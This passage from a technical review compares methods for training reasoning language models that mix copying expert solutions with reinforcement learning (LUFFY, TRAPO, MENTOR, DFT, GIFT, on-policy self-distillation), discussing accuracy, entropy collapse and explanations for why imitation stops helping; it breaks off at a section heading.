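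Mixed groups without shaping had better validation performance than ordinary reinforcement learning early on, but then levelled off and finished about equal to it. LUFFY kept improving. The entropy of ordinary reinforcement learning was close to zero after about 200 steps, while LUFFY's stayed higher throughout.

This is good evidence that the weights matter, but it doesn't show whether the policy learned DeepSeek-R1's reasoning or mainly its style. On 1,000 held-out problems, LUFFY's responses had a BLEU score (overlap in wording, from 0 to 100) of 44.8 against DeepSeek-R1's, much closer to SFT's 57.5 than to ordinary reinforcement learning's 8.8.

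### What LUFFY gained

For the full LUFFY run, Yan and colleagues started with 94,000 problems and kept 45,000 after removing wrong solutions and those longer than 8,192 tokens. They report gains of 6.4 points on the six mathematics tests and 6.2 on the other subjects over the best earlier published models, which other groups had trained on different data. Compared with their own run of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, LUFFY scored 4.6 points higher in mathematics and only 0.5 higher on the other subjects (57.8% against 57.3%). So LUFFY avoided the losses that SFT caused outside mathematics, but it hardly improved on training without an expert there. A longer LUFFY run of 860 steps reached 61.8% on the other subjects, but the run without an expert didn't get the extra steps.

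On AIME 2025, the newer of the two AIME exams, LUFFY averaged 23.1% over 32 tries per question, compared with 15.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Llama-3.1-8B gives the clearest case for expert solutions, because it is too weak to find many correct answers alone. Yan and colleagues made an easy set of 7,300 problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved within 2,000 tokens, and a harder set of 25,400 that it had solved within 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked on the easy set, but on the harder one its training reward fell to zero. LUFFY's reward rose steadily on both, which suggests that expert solutions can keep training going where it would otherwise stop. The resulting model was still weak. Trained on the easy set, it averaged 13.2% on the mathematics tests, compared with 9.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 17.1% for Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama.

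### Adding a weighted SFT term

An SFT term added to the reward objective doesn't automatically weaken as the policy improves. When Yan and colleagues applied the ordinary SFT loss to one expert solution per problem and reinforcement learning to seven rollouts, accuracy was 40.1%, below either method alone. The policy's responses also grew longer than the expert solutions it was copying. In a preliminary test by Fu and colleagues, however, a plain sum of the two losses beat both ordinary reinforcement learning and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. A constant SFT term is therefore not always harmful, but it is risky enough that later methods adjust its weight.

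According to *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), CHORD adjusts the weight in two ways. A global coefficient shifts training from imitation towards exploration, and a factor of $\pi(1-\pi)$ scales the SFT loss at each token. This factor is small for tokens to which the policy assigns very high or very low probability. As the table shows, CHORD gives a token at probability 0.01 no more weight than mixed groups without shaping do. It differs from them mainly in giving less weight to tokens that are already likely.

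Zhong and colleagues reran CHORD on the common setup and measured accuracies of 45.2% in mathematics and 57.4% on other subjects, almost the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also replaced the token weights in their own method, MOER (described below), with CHORD's and changed nothing else. Accuracy in mathematics barely changed, from 49.1% to 48.9%, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 59.0% to 56.5%. The two versions had similar training curves. This test isolates the effect of CHORD's token weights, but not that of its global coefficient.

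SRFT weights the SFT term by $0.5\,e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy. The weight is 0.5 when entropy is 0 and about 0.18 when entropy is 1, so an uncertain policy copies less. SRFT also includes the expert solution in the GRPO group, as LUFFY does. It weights the policy's own correct rollouts by $0.1\,e^{H}$, which shrinks as entropy falls and so reduces the pressure to narrow the range of responses further.

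Fu and colleagues report that SRFT averages 59.1% on five mathematics tests, against 49.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 54.5% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Fixing the SFT weight at 1 lowered the result to 55.1%, and fixing the weight on correct rollouts at 1 lowered it to 56.2%. They conclude that the gain comes from adapting the weights to entropy. But a fixed weight of 1 is at least twice any value the SFT weight can take in SRFT, so a smaller constant might have done as well. In their training curve, entropy falls quickly under ordinary reinforcement learning and stays steadier under SRFT, with no late decline.

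### Expert openings that the policy completes

Giving the model the start of an expert solution brings it closer to a correct answer but leaves it to finish the solution itself. QuestA is a simple version of this method that adds the first half of the expert solution to the prompt as a hint. In *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) found that QuestA raised average accuracy across nine tests from 42.8% to 44.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it from 20.6% to 19.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that the weaker model couldn't finish the solutions even when given the first half.

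In TRAPO, from Su and colleagues, the policy's success rate on a problem determines whether it gets help from an expert solution. The policy first makes four attempts alone. If fewer than half succeed, it gets the first 20% of the solution for the next two attempts. It gets the first 50% for the seventh attempt if its success rate so far is below 70%, and the whole solution for the eighth if the rate is below 90%. When its success rate is at or above the threshold, it makes the attempt unaided. Even a policy that has solved the problem in six of seven attempts therefore gets the whole solution for the eighth.

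The policy learns from its own completions through GRPO and from the expert's opening through a modified SFT loss. Ordinary SFT weights the gradient of a token's probability by $1/\pi$, which is 100 at a probability of 0.01. TRAPO caps this weight at 10. Su and colleagues motivate the cap with a small simulation in which they trained a distribution with two peaks to match one with three. During training, the model put probability between the peaks, where neither the starting distribution nor the target had any. They argue that such gaps in a language model correspond to repetition and broken text. SFT alone can eventually correct this, but TRAPO samples new rollouts between updates, so reinforcement learning would train on the broken text.

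With unlimited training, the cap would also make the policy drop the expert's least likely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If the expert gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the policy's final probabilities are about 0.63, 0.37 and 0. TRAPO therefore loses some of the expert's variety in exchange for stability.

For unlikely tokens, LUFFY raises a weight that was too small, while TRAPO lowers one that was too large. At a token probability of 0.01, the resulting weights are close, at 0.082 for LUFFY and 0.099 for TRAPO. The methods differ much more on likely tokens, where TRAPO copies the expert as strongly as SFT does and LUFFY hardly copies at all.

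Su and colleagues compared ways of using the same expert openings. On five mathematics tests, ordinary GRPO scored 50.4%. Adding the openings without training on their tokens raised this to 52.7%, and adding LUFFY's loss on those tokens raised it to 53.6%. The capped loss gave 56.6%, but the ordinary SFT loss, which is uncapped, reduced accuracy to 32.3%. This 24-point difference is the strongest evidence in these papers that the weight on unlikely expert tokens can determine whether training works.

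In shorter runs of 100 steps, giving the policy at least 10% of the solution on every attempt lowered average accuracy across six tests from 39.4% to 34.1%, so the unaided attempts are important too. In the full run, TRAPO's entropy fell at first and then settled above GRPO's, and its final reward was also higher.

Wrong completions are a particular risk when the policy is given only the opening of an expert solution. MOER starts by giving the policy the expert's full reasoning and gradually shortens it to 10% during training. If the policy's completion is wrong, MOER replaces the attempt with the full expert solution. It also applies the SFT-style loss to correct completions, because the policy wrote them from a point it would rarely reach alone. Without the replacement step, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 49.1% to 46.2%, and the run eventually collapsed as entropy rose sharply.

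### Expert help at uncertain tokens

MENTOR, the method Jiang and colleagues propose, doesn't use a written solution. An expert model runs alongside the policy and influences the choice of token where the policy is uncertain. The next-token distribution is

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}=(1-w_t)\,\pi_\theta+w_t\,\pi_{\text{expert}},\qquad w_t=\min(1,\,H_t/\gamma),$$

where $H_t$ is the policy's entropy at that position and $\gamma$ is a threshold that about 95% of tokens in a batch fall below. At half the threshold, policy and expert count equally, and above it the expert chooses alone. A mixed rollout earns a positive advantage if it beats the average of the policy's own rollouts and otherwise has no effect. The weight on these rollouts falls to zero over 120 steps.

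The motivation is a limit on how varied a successful policy can be. Suppose a policy can reach $N$ different rollouts on a problem, of which $K$ are correct, and its expected reward is $C$. The entropy of its distribution over whole rollouts is then at most

$$-C\ln C-(1-C)\ln(1-C)+C\ln K+(1-C)\ln(N-K).$$

With $N$ = 1,000 and $K$ = 10, raising the expected reward from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers this ceiling from about 6.5 to 3.1. With $K$ = 100, it falls only from 6.9 to 5.2. A policy that can produce more correct solutions can therefore improve without narrowing as much. Mixing in expert tokens at uncertain points can lead to many new correct solutions, while a fixed expert solution adds only one.

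On Qwen2.5-7B, MENTOR averaged 46.7% over nine tests, while LUFFY and ordinary reinforcement learning both scored 42.8%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, expert help at high-entropy tokens gave 81.4% accuracy. To test whether the position of the help matters, Jiang and colleagues let the expert choose a random 20% of the tokens instead, and accuracy was 77.6%, close to GRPO's 76.8%. Keeping the weight on mixed rollouts at 1 throughout gave 78.2%, so withdrawing the expert helped. Entropy fell more slowly with MENTOR than with ordinary reinforcement learning and ended slightly higher.

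The comparison with LUFFY isn't entirely fair, because the two used different experts. LUFFY copied solutions from DeepSeek-R1, while MENTOR needed an expert with the same vocabulary as the policy, so it used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. MENTOR also took 627 seconds per step, against 560 for LUFFY and 244 for GRPO.

### Which runs declined late

The papers that introduced these methods mostly show falling entropy or a plateau, with little sign that accuracy declines. Zhong and colleagues, who reran several of the methods, found the clearest declines.

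| Run | What happened | Late decline or reduced variety? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups without shaping, Yan and colleagues | Entropy fell quickly and accuracy levelled off | Reduced variety |
| LUFFY with the usual settings, Zhong and colleagues | Entropy and response length became unstable late in training | Late instability |
| LUFFY with four updates per batch of rollouts, Zhong and colleagues | Accuracy fell and entropy rose sharply midway | Decline |
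| LUFFY on a 14-billion-parameter model, Zhong and colleagues | Training collapsed midway | Decline |
| TRAPO, Zhong and colleagues | Training collapsed early as responses grew very long | Early collapse |
| Full expert solutions with MOER's losses, Zhong and colleagues | Training stayed stable, with lower entropy than full MOER | Reduced variety |

LUFFY's sharp decline with four updates per batch differs from the failure that shaping was meant to fix, because entropy rose instead of falling. Zhong and colleagues attribute the decline to removing the clipping limit on the policy's own rollouts, a change that had added 2.3 points in the original ablation. Without clipping, single tokens can cause very large updates, and extra updates on the same batch make this worse. When they kept the full expert solutions but restored clipping and changed the loss on expert tokens, the late collapse disappeared.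 Copying whole solutions throughout training therefore doesn't by itself cause collapse.

Their tables also don't show LUFFY's decline, because they report results from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. That checkpoint scored 48.4% in mathematics, but LUFFY later became unstable.

The TRAPO result is harder to interpret. The model trained with TRAPO averaged 2.0% in mathematics, far below the untrained model's 19.0%, while the original paper reports 56.6% on a similar set of tests. Zhong and colleagues think that TRAPO uses too much expert text, since up to half of a group can contain it. The settings may also have differed. The original TRAPO run had two expert solutions for each problem, and its paper gives a learning rate in the appendix that is five times smaller than the one in the main text. Whatever the cause, the collapse came early in training, so it isn't evidence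 that copying expert solutions fails later on.

Pass@k results also complicate the idea that copying reduces variety, because a policy that learns from an expert can have low entropy and still solve problems that it could not solve before. On AIME 2025, Zhong and colleagues found that LUFFY and MOER solved more problems than either the untrained model or ordinary reinforcement learning at every number of tries from 1 to 256. SFT was slightly ahead of both up to 16 tries, but at 256 tries it had solved 60.5% of the problems, while LUFFY and MOER had each solved 66.7%. Su and colleagues saw a similar pattern on AIME 2024, where the untrained model overtook GRPO given enough tries, while models that had copied expert solutions kept improving with more tries.

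## Why copied solutions stop helping

Most of the runs in the previous section mixed copying with reinforcement learning, so they don't show which feature of copying does the damage. Researchers have proposed four explanations:

- Correct solutions never show the policy how to get out of a mistake.
- The SFT loss pushes hardest on the tokens that the policy finds least likely.
- Copying moves the policy further from its starting point than reinforcement learning does.
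- The policy learns one solution's route or wording instead of the method behind it.

Several of these can be true at once, but they call for different remedies, because some blame the text and others the loss.

### Correct solutions don't show how to recover from a mistake

During SFT, every prefix the policy trains on comes from the expert. When it solves a problem alone, it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, a 50-step attempt is error-free with probability $0.99^{50}\approx 0.605$, so about 40% of attempts reach a position that the training solutions may never have covered.

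The cost depends on what happens next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound so that the total cost grows with the square of the task's length. In the worst case the policy never recovers, and every step after the first error is also wrong. If the first error comes at step $t$ of $T$, that makes $T-t+1$ wrong steps. The chance that the first error falls on any given step is at most $\varepsilon$, the error rate on the expert's prefixes, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

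$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le T^2\varepsilon.$$

A policy that recovered after each error would average only $T\varepsilon$ wrong steps over $T$ steps with error rate $\varepsilon$. At a 1% error rate, a 50-step solution would average 10.9 wrong steps without recovery and 0.5 with it. For a 100-step solution, the averages would be 37.2 without recovery and 1 with it.

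This problem is less severe for reasoning models for two reasons. First, a problem scored only on its final answer can be failed only once, so the failure rate is at most $T\varepsilon$ and can't grow quadratically. Recovery still matters a lot. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 50 steps, if every clean attempt succeeds, a policy that never recovers scores about 60%, and one that repairs half of its faulty attempts scores about 80%. Second, $\varepsilon$ counts every departure from the expert's choice, and in written reasoning many departures are just different wording.

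The classic remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's own attempts.
2. Let the policy act, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

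With DAgger, the policy learns what the expert would do after the policy's own mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove that the excess cost over $T$ steps is then at most about $uT\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states the policy visits, and $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the excess cost grows at most in proportion to $T$. If a mistake is permanent, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying. Written reasoning should be a favourable case, since a model can go back and redo a step. DAgger beat earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. Distillation on the policy's own rollouts is closely related, and some later methods have an expert continue the policy's faulty attempt.

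There is a strong theoretical reply. Dylan Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that copying with the log loss, the loss SFT uses, need not get worse with length at all. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, a paper that Foster also co-wrote, restate the result. With $n$ expert solutions, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

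$$D_H^2(\text{policy},\text{expert})\le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance between the policy's and the expert's distributions over whole solutions, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could choose from. The policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most $D_H$. If $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ were 200, then 40,000 solutions would bring the policy within 10 percentage points of the expert, whether a solution took 50 steps or 5,000. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. Log loss is summed over all the tokens of a solution, so fitting whole solutions well requires a lower error rate per step as solutions get longer.

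The result assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy, that training finds the policy that gives the solutions the highest probability, and that the solutions are independent samples from that one expert. It also assumes that the range of possible policies doesn't grow with solution length, which is reasonable when one network writes every step.

The assumption that the model can represent the expert is doubtful when a 7-billion-parameter model copies DeepSeek-R1. Rohatgi and colleagues say it may fail when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. They construct examples in which the student can represent a policy close to the expert, but training with log loss produces one that gets further from the expert as sequences get longer. They also prove that no loss made of separate terms for each token can avoid this in the worst case, including the losses used in online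 methods such as DAgger. So collecting the expert's advice on the policy's own mistakes isn't guaranteed to solve the problem when the policy is too weak to follow that advice.

Long reasoning traces also weaken the premise. DeepSeek-R1's solutions often include second thoughts and corrected mistakes, so a policy that copies them is trained on some examples of recovery, though from the expert's mistakes rather than its own. The argument also predicts only that copying will fall short of the expert, especially on long problems, not that accuracy will rise and then fall during training.

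### The loss pushes hardest on improbable tokens

A second explanation leaves the text alone and blames the loss. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite SFT as if it were reinforcement learning. For a problem $x$ with expert solution $y^*$, the SFT update follows $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$. Written as an average over the policy's own samples $y$, the same update is

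$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The two sides are equal because the average weights each sample by its probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which cancels the denominator, and the indicator $\mathbf 1[y=y^*]$ is zero for every sample except the expert's. As a policy gradient, SFT gives a reward of 1 for reproducing the expert's text exactly and 0 for anything else, then divides that reward by the text's probability. Wu and colleagues argue that this division makes updates unstable and leads the model to overfit unusual expert text.

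The derivation is correct, and it shows that SFT pushes much harder on unlikely tokens than a reward would. But the weight is less alarming than it looks. A token with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100, but the policy would sample it only once in 100 tries, so the weight and the sampling rate cancel on average.

One proposed remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the policy's current probability for that token and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. Training on 100,000 solutions from the public NuminaMath-CoT collection raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five mathematics tests from 15.9% to 18.0% with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and to 31.6% with DFT. On the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench, SFT lowered the score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%.

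Later comparisons disagree about whether DFT helps. *RASFT* (Miao, Liu et al., 2026) again found a large gain from DFT on NuminaMath solutions, but *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) found none on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. *GIFT* (Zhao, Ma et al., 2026) followed each kind of fine-tuning with GRPO, and the models that began with DFT ended up worse.

| Study and model | Expert solutions | Sampling temperature in tests | SFT | DFT |
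|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NuminaMath | 1.0 | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| Miao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NuminaMath | 1.0 | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6 | 48.5% | 48.4% |
| GIFT, Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, after GRPO | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6 | 55.1% | 50.9% |

The upper and lower halves of the table differ in both the source of the solutions and the test temperature. A lower sampling temperature makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often. DFT strengthens tokens that are already likely under the policy, so it could score better at temperature 1.0 because its outputs are less random. Testing at 0.6 gives every model some of that benefit. Comparing SFT and DFT at both temperatures would show how much of the gain this explains.

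LUFFY's results also give reason to doubt that less weight is always better. Without shaping, its mixed groups push a token's logit by $\pi(1-\pi)$, the same as DFT, and they did no better than training without an expert. With too little weight on unlikely tokens, training mostly reinforces tokens the policy already gave high probability, though TRAPO did badly with the full SFT weight.

Other methods leave the weight on rare tokens in place and try to stop the policy from becoming too certain. GIFT changes the target. SFT's target gives the expert's token a probability of 1. GIFT takes the starting model's log-probabilities, adds a constant $\beta$ to the expert's token and rescales, so a token that started at probability $p$ has the target

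$$\frac{e^{\beta}p}{1+(e^{\beta}-1)p}.$$

After GRPO, GIFT averaged 59.6% on Qwen2.5-7B and 39.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 55.1% and 34.1% for ordinary SFT. On Llama, where $\beta$ was 10, a token with an initial probability of one in 10,000 has a target probability of 0.69, which is much softer than SFT's target of 1. On Qwen, where $\beta$ was 20, even a token with an initial probability of one in a million has a target of 0.998, almost the same as SFT's, so a softer target is an unconvincing explanation for Qwen's gain.

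In one case from the same experiments, reinforcement learning barely changed the score of a model that had already learned to copy solutions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.2% after SFT alone and 55.1% after SFT followed by GRPO. Before GRPO, the SFT and GIFT models solved almost the same share of mathematics problems on one try (46.6% and 46.1%), but within eight tries the GIFT model solved 63.2% and the SFT model 58.0%.

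During SFT, Wang and colleagues pull the policy towards a slowly updated copy of itself at a higher temperature, mostly at positions where its predictions are uncertain. This raised average accuracy in mathematics from 48.5% to 51.0%, and the advantage grew to 5.0 points after reinforcement learning. Simply rewarding entropy during SFT gave 48.1%. Ordinary SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions roughly doubled their model's entropy, from 0.15 to 0.31, so copying didn't make this model's predictions more certain.

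### Copying moves the policy further from its start

A problem usually has many correct solutions, so two policies can both be perfectly accurate but differ greatly in how far they have moved from the original policy. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 40% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the remaining 50%. Reinforcement learning can raise both methods in proportion, to 80% and 20%. Copying an expert who always uses method B moves the policy to 100% B. The KL divergence from the new policy to the old one is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ in the first case and $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ in the second.

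Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this distance explains forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they ran SFT and GRPO with dozens of settings, without a KL penalty, so that they could compare models with equal accuracy on the new task. They then measured how much worse the models had become at unrelated tasks, such as general knowledge and programming for the language models. GRPO left the old abilities nearly unchanged. With SFT, models that did better on the new task lost more of their old abilities, and the difference between the two methods was largest in mathematics.

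To find the cause of forgetting, the researchers trained a small image classifier to recognise digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so the classifier could reach perfect accuracy in many ways. The KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothing. For the language models, the figure was 71%.

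Shenfeld and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the effect of the SFT loss from that of the training data. When they gave SFT the correct labels closest to the classifier's original behaviour, it forgot less than reinforcement learning did. When they ran SFT on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning, it matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. The SFT loss is therefore not enough to cause forgetting, and how much the model forgot depended on the training data. They also compared methods with and without negative updates for wrong answers. The two methods that used samples from the model being trained stayed closer to the starting model, even though one of them ignored wrong answers.

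*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) tests models on new tasks rather than old abilities. It trained them on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, a navigation environment, then changed the rules or the images. Gains from reinforcement learning carried over to the changed versions, while models trained with SFT tended to memorise the training rules. All the reinforcement learning runs started from a model that had already had SFT, because they needed it to produce answers in a stable format, so the result is evidence against continuing SFT for too long, not against using it at all. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that take both text and images, treats the gap as a data problem and tries to close it by filtering the examples. It also notes that copying a stronger model can beat reinforcement learning when the student is fairly small.

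How far training moves a model from its starting policy explains forgetting better than it explains accuracy on the task being trained. When Wang and colleagues added a KL penalty to SFT to keep the policy near its start, accuracy in mathematics fell from 48.5% to 46.6% and other subjects did not improve. In the GIFT experiments, GIFT and SFT moved Qwen2.5-7B almost equally far (0.39 and 0.40), but their results after GRPO differed by 4.5 points.

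Moving further can also be how a policy gets solutions it didn't have. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, compared public models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They drew 256 responses per problem, grouped the ones with similar text, and counted the groups separately for correct and incorrect responses. The averages per problem for the 1.5-billion-parameter models were:

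| Model | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, incorrect | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1 solutions | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

Reinforcement learning mainly removed wrong paths, and SFT mainly added correct ones. Matsutani and colleagues also sorted the sentences of the responses into 2,000 types of step and ranked the types by how often each model used them. After reinforcement learning, frequency fell with rank about 2.5 times as steeply as before, so the model relied on fewer types of step. After SFT, it fell only about a third as steeply as before, so the model used the types more evenly.

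These counts somewhat overstate the case for copying. They don't compare equal numbers of correct responses, which favours the models that solve more problems. The grouping measures overlapping characters, and DeepSeek-R1's long style leaves more room for wording to vary. The models also had different training data. Even so, a fivefold rise in correct groups on AIME 2024 is hard to reconcile with the idea that copying always narrows a policy.

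### The policy learns one route, or just its wording

An expert solution shows one way to solve a problem that may have several. Miao and colleagues argue that training a model to reproduce that solution token by token teaches its surface form and suppresses approaches the model already had. If they are right, copying should hurt most on problems the model can already solve, and showing it a greater variety of correct solutions should help.

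RASFT acts on both points. The policy attempts a problem several times, and the share of correct rollouts, $\zeta$, sets the weight of the expert solution:

$$W=W_{\min}+(1-\zeta)(W_{\max}-W_{\min}).$$

If every rollout fails, RASFT gives the expert solution full weight and trains on nothing else. As the policy improves, RASFT lowers that weight and adds the policy's own correct rollouts to the training text. To save computation, it does this only for problems of intermediate difficulty and uses the expert solution alone for the rest. The loss also includes DFT's token weight and a factor that shrinks updates towards text whose probability has already risen a lot.

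On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, RASFT averaged 27.7% over six mathematics tests. The average fell to 25.1% without the policy's own rollouts and to 25.5% with the expert's weight fixed, so the rollouts and adaptive weights both seem to help. But DFT, which changes only the token weights, scored 24.2% against 13.5% for SFT, about three quarters of RASFT's total gain. On the 7-billion-parameter model, RASFT was only 0.3 points ahead of DFT. These tests were also run at temperature 1.0, so the same uncertainty about DFT's share applies.

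Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Imitation*, replace the solution with a strategy. DeepSeek-R1 summarizes its own solution as a problem type, an approach and general steps, leaving out the calculations and the answer. Their method, strategy-guided policy optimization (SGPO), samples eight attempts from the policy without the strategy and four with it in the prompt. GRPO trains the policy on the eight unguided attempts. SGPO then picks the correct guided attempt that the policy would have been most likely to write without the strategy. It trains the policy without the strategy to match the same policy's next-token probabilities with the strategy, skipping tokens where the two differ too much. This part of the loss gets more weight on problems where the strategy raises the success rate.

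| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average over four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 42.2% |
| SFT | 42.7% |
| LUFFY | 48.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 49.9% |
| SGPO | 52.1% |
| SGPO with SFT on the guided attempts instead of matching probabilities | 49.3% |
| SGPO without GRPO on the unguided attempts | 48.6% |
| SGPO without its limits on which attempts and tokens to match | 45.3% |

The table doesn't show that strategies are better than solutions, because Shi and colleagues changed the loss and the limits at the same time. Testing this would take a run with the full solution in the prompt and everything else the same. The result with SFT on the guided attempts is more informative because both runs used the same text, all written by the policy. Copying every token scored 2.8 points lower than matching probabilities. Matching mainly affects the tokens whose probabilities the strategy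 changes, such as those that introduce a common denominator, and has little effect on routine wording.

In the run without GRPO, reward grew quickly at first, then entropy dropped sharply and reward stalled. People usually blame this pattern on copying an expert, but this policy was learning from its own guided attempts and had no expert solution to imitate. An early gain followed by a stall therefore does not by itself show that expert text is the cause.

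### Which explanations concern the text and which the loss

The lack of practice at recovering is a matter of where the prefixes come from, and the single route is a matter of having only one solution to copy. Both concern the source of the text. The weight on improbable tokens concerns the loss. Learning the wording can come from either, since a different expert would write differently and a different loss could ignore routine tokens. Distance from the start is a result of training that both can change, though the experiments in *RL's Razor* point mainly to the text. Comparing SFT with GRPO can't separate these explanations, because it changes the text, the token weights and the use of wrong answers all at once. Each one needs a comparison that changes a single thing:

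| Explanation | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| No practice at recovering | Whether the expert's next steps follow its own prefixes or the policy's | The expert, the loss and the amount of text |
| Too much weight on improbable tokens | The weight on each token | The solutions and the test temperature |
| Distance from the start | Whether the correct solutions are close to the starting policy or far from it | The loss and the accuracy reached |
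| One route | One correct solution per problem or several | The loss and the amount of text |
| Learning the wording | Whether training copies every token or matches probabilities | The solutions |

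## Copying a version of the model that has seen the solution

In on-policy self-distillation, the policy learns on its own rollouts from an informed teacher, a copy of itself that usually has a correct solution in its prompt. If copying fails because the model didn't write the solutions, this method should work better than SFT. It brings quick gains, but several groups report that accuracy later falls, and they disagree about why.

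### One training step

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced the version called OPSD. Each step has three parts:

1. The policy gets the problem alone and writes one rollout.
2. The software runs that rollout through the teacher, whose prompt contains the problem, the reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way.
3. At every position, the update moves the policy's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

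The teacher never writes a solution. As *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes it, the same output is replayed under both prompts. With $y^*$ for the reference solution and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the loss is

$$L_{\text{OPSD}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y^*,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

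Suppose the policy is partway through an equation that the reference solution factors, and only three next tokens are possible:

| Next token | Policy | Teacher | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "factor" | 0.20 | 0.70 | +0.50 |
| "expand" | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| "wait" | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

The forward KL at this position is about 0.58, and the push on each logit is the teacher's probability minus the policy's. This push doesn't depend on which token the policy samples next or whether its final answer is right, so OPSD learns even from problems on which every rollout fails.

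SDPO, which Hübotter and colleagues developed at about the same time, takes its extra information from the policy's own attempts. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the teacher's prompt includes another rollout from the same group, one that succeeded. If there is none, it includes whatever feedback the environment returned.

| | OPSD | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
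| Extra information in the teacher's prompt | Reference solution from the dataset | A successful rollout on the same problem, or feedback |
| Rollouts per problem | One | Several |
| Teacher's weights | Frozen at the starting model | A slowly updated average of the policy's weights |
| Signal when every rollout fails | Yes | Only if there is feedback |

### Why this is still copying

The solution still influences which tokens gain probability. In the example, SFT on a solution with "factor" at this point would change the three logits by +0.80, −0.50 and −0.30. OPSD changes them in the same directions, but by smaller amounts.

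This kind of copying does not use the reward. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, point out that a token the teacher favours gains probability even in a rollout that ends in a wrong answer. By the same logic, a correct rollout can lose probability wherever its approach differs from the solution's.

SDPO creates a different bias because it copies one of the policy's own solutions, and the policy's most common method is the most likely to end up in the teacher's prompt. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* shows that ideal reinforcement learning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally correct rollouts, while self-distillation can move it further from 1.

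Unlike SFT, both methods train on the policy's own mistakes, so in principle the teacher could show the policy how to recover from them, as the expert does in DAgger. But to do that, the teacher has to recognise the mistake. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found that a solution in the prompt helps the teacher solve problems and recover from errors, but doesn't reliably help it recognise them.

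### The early gains

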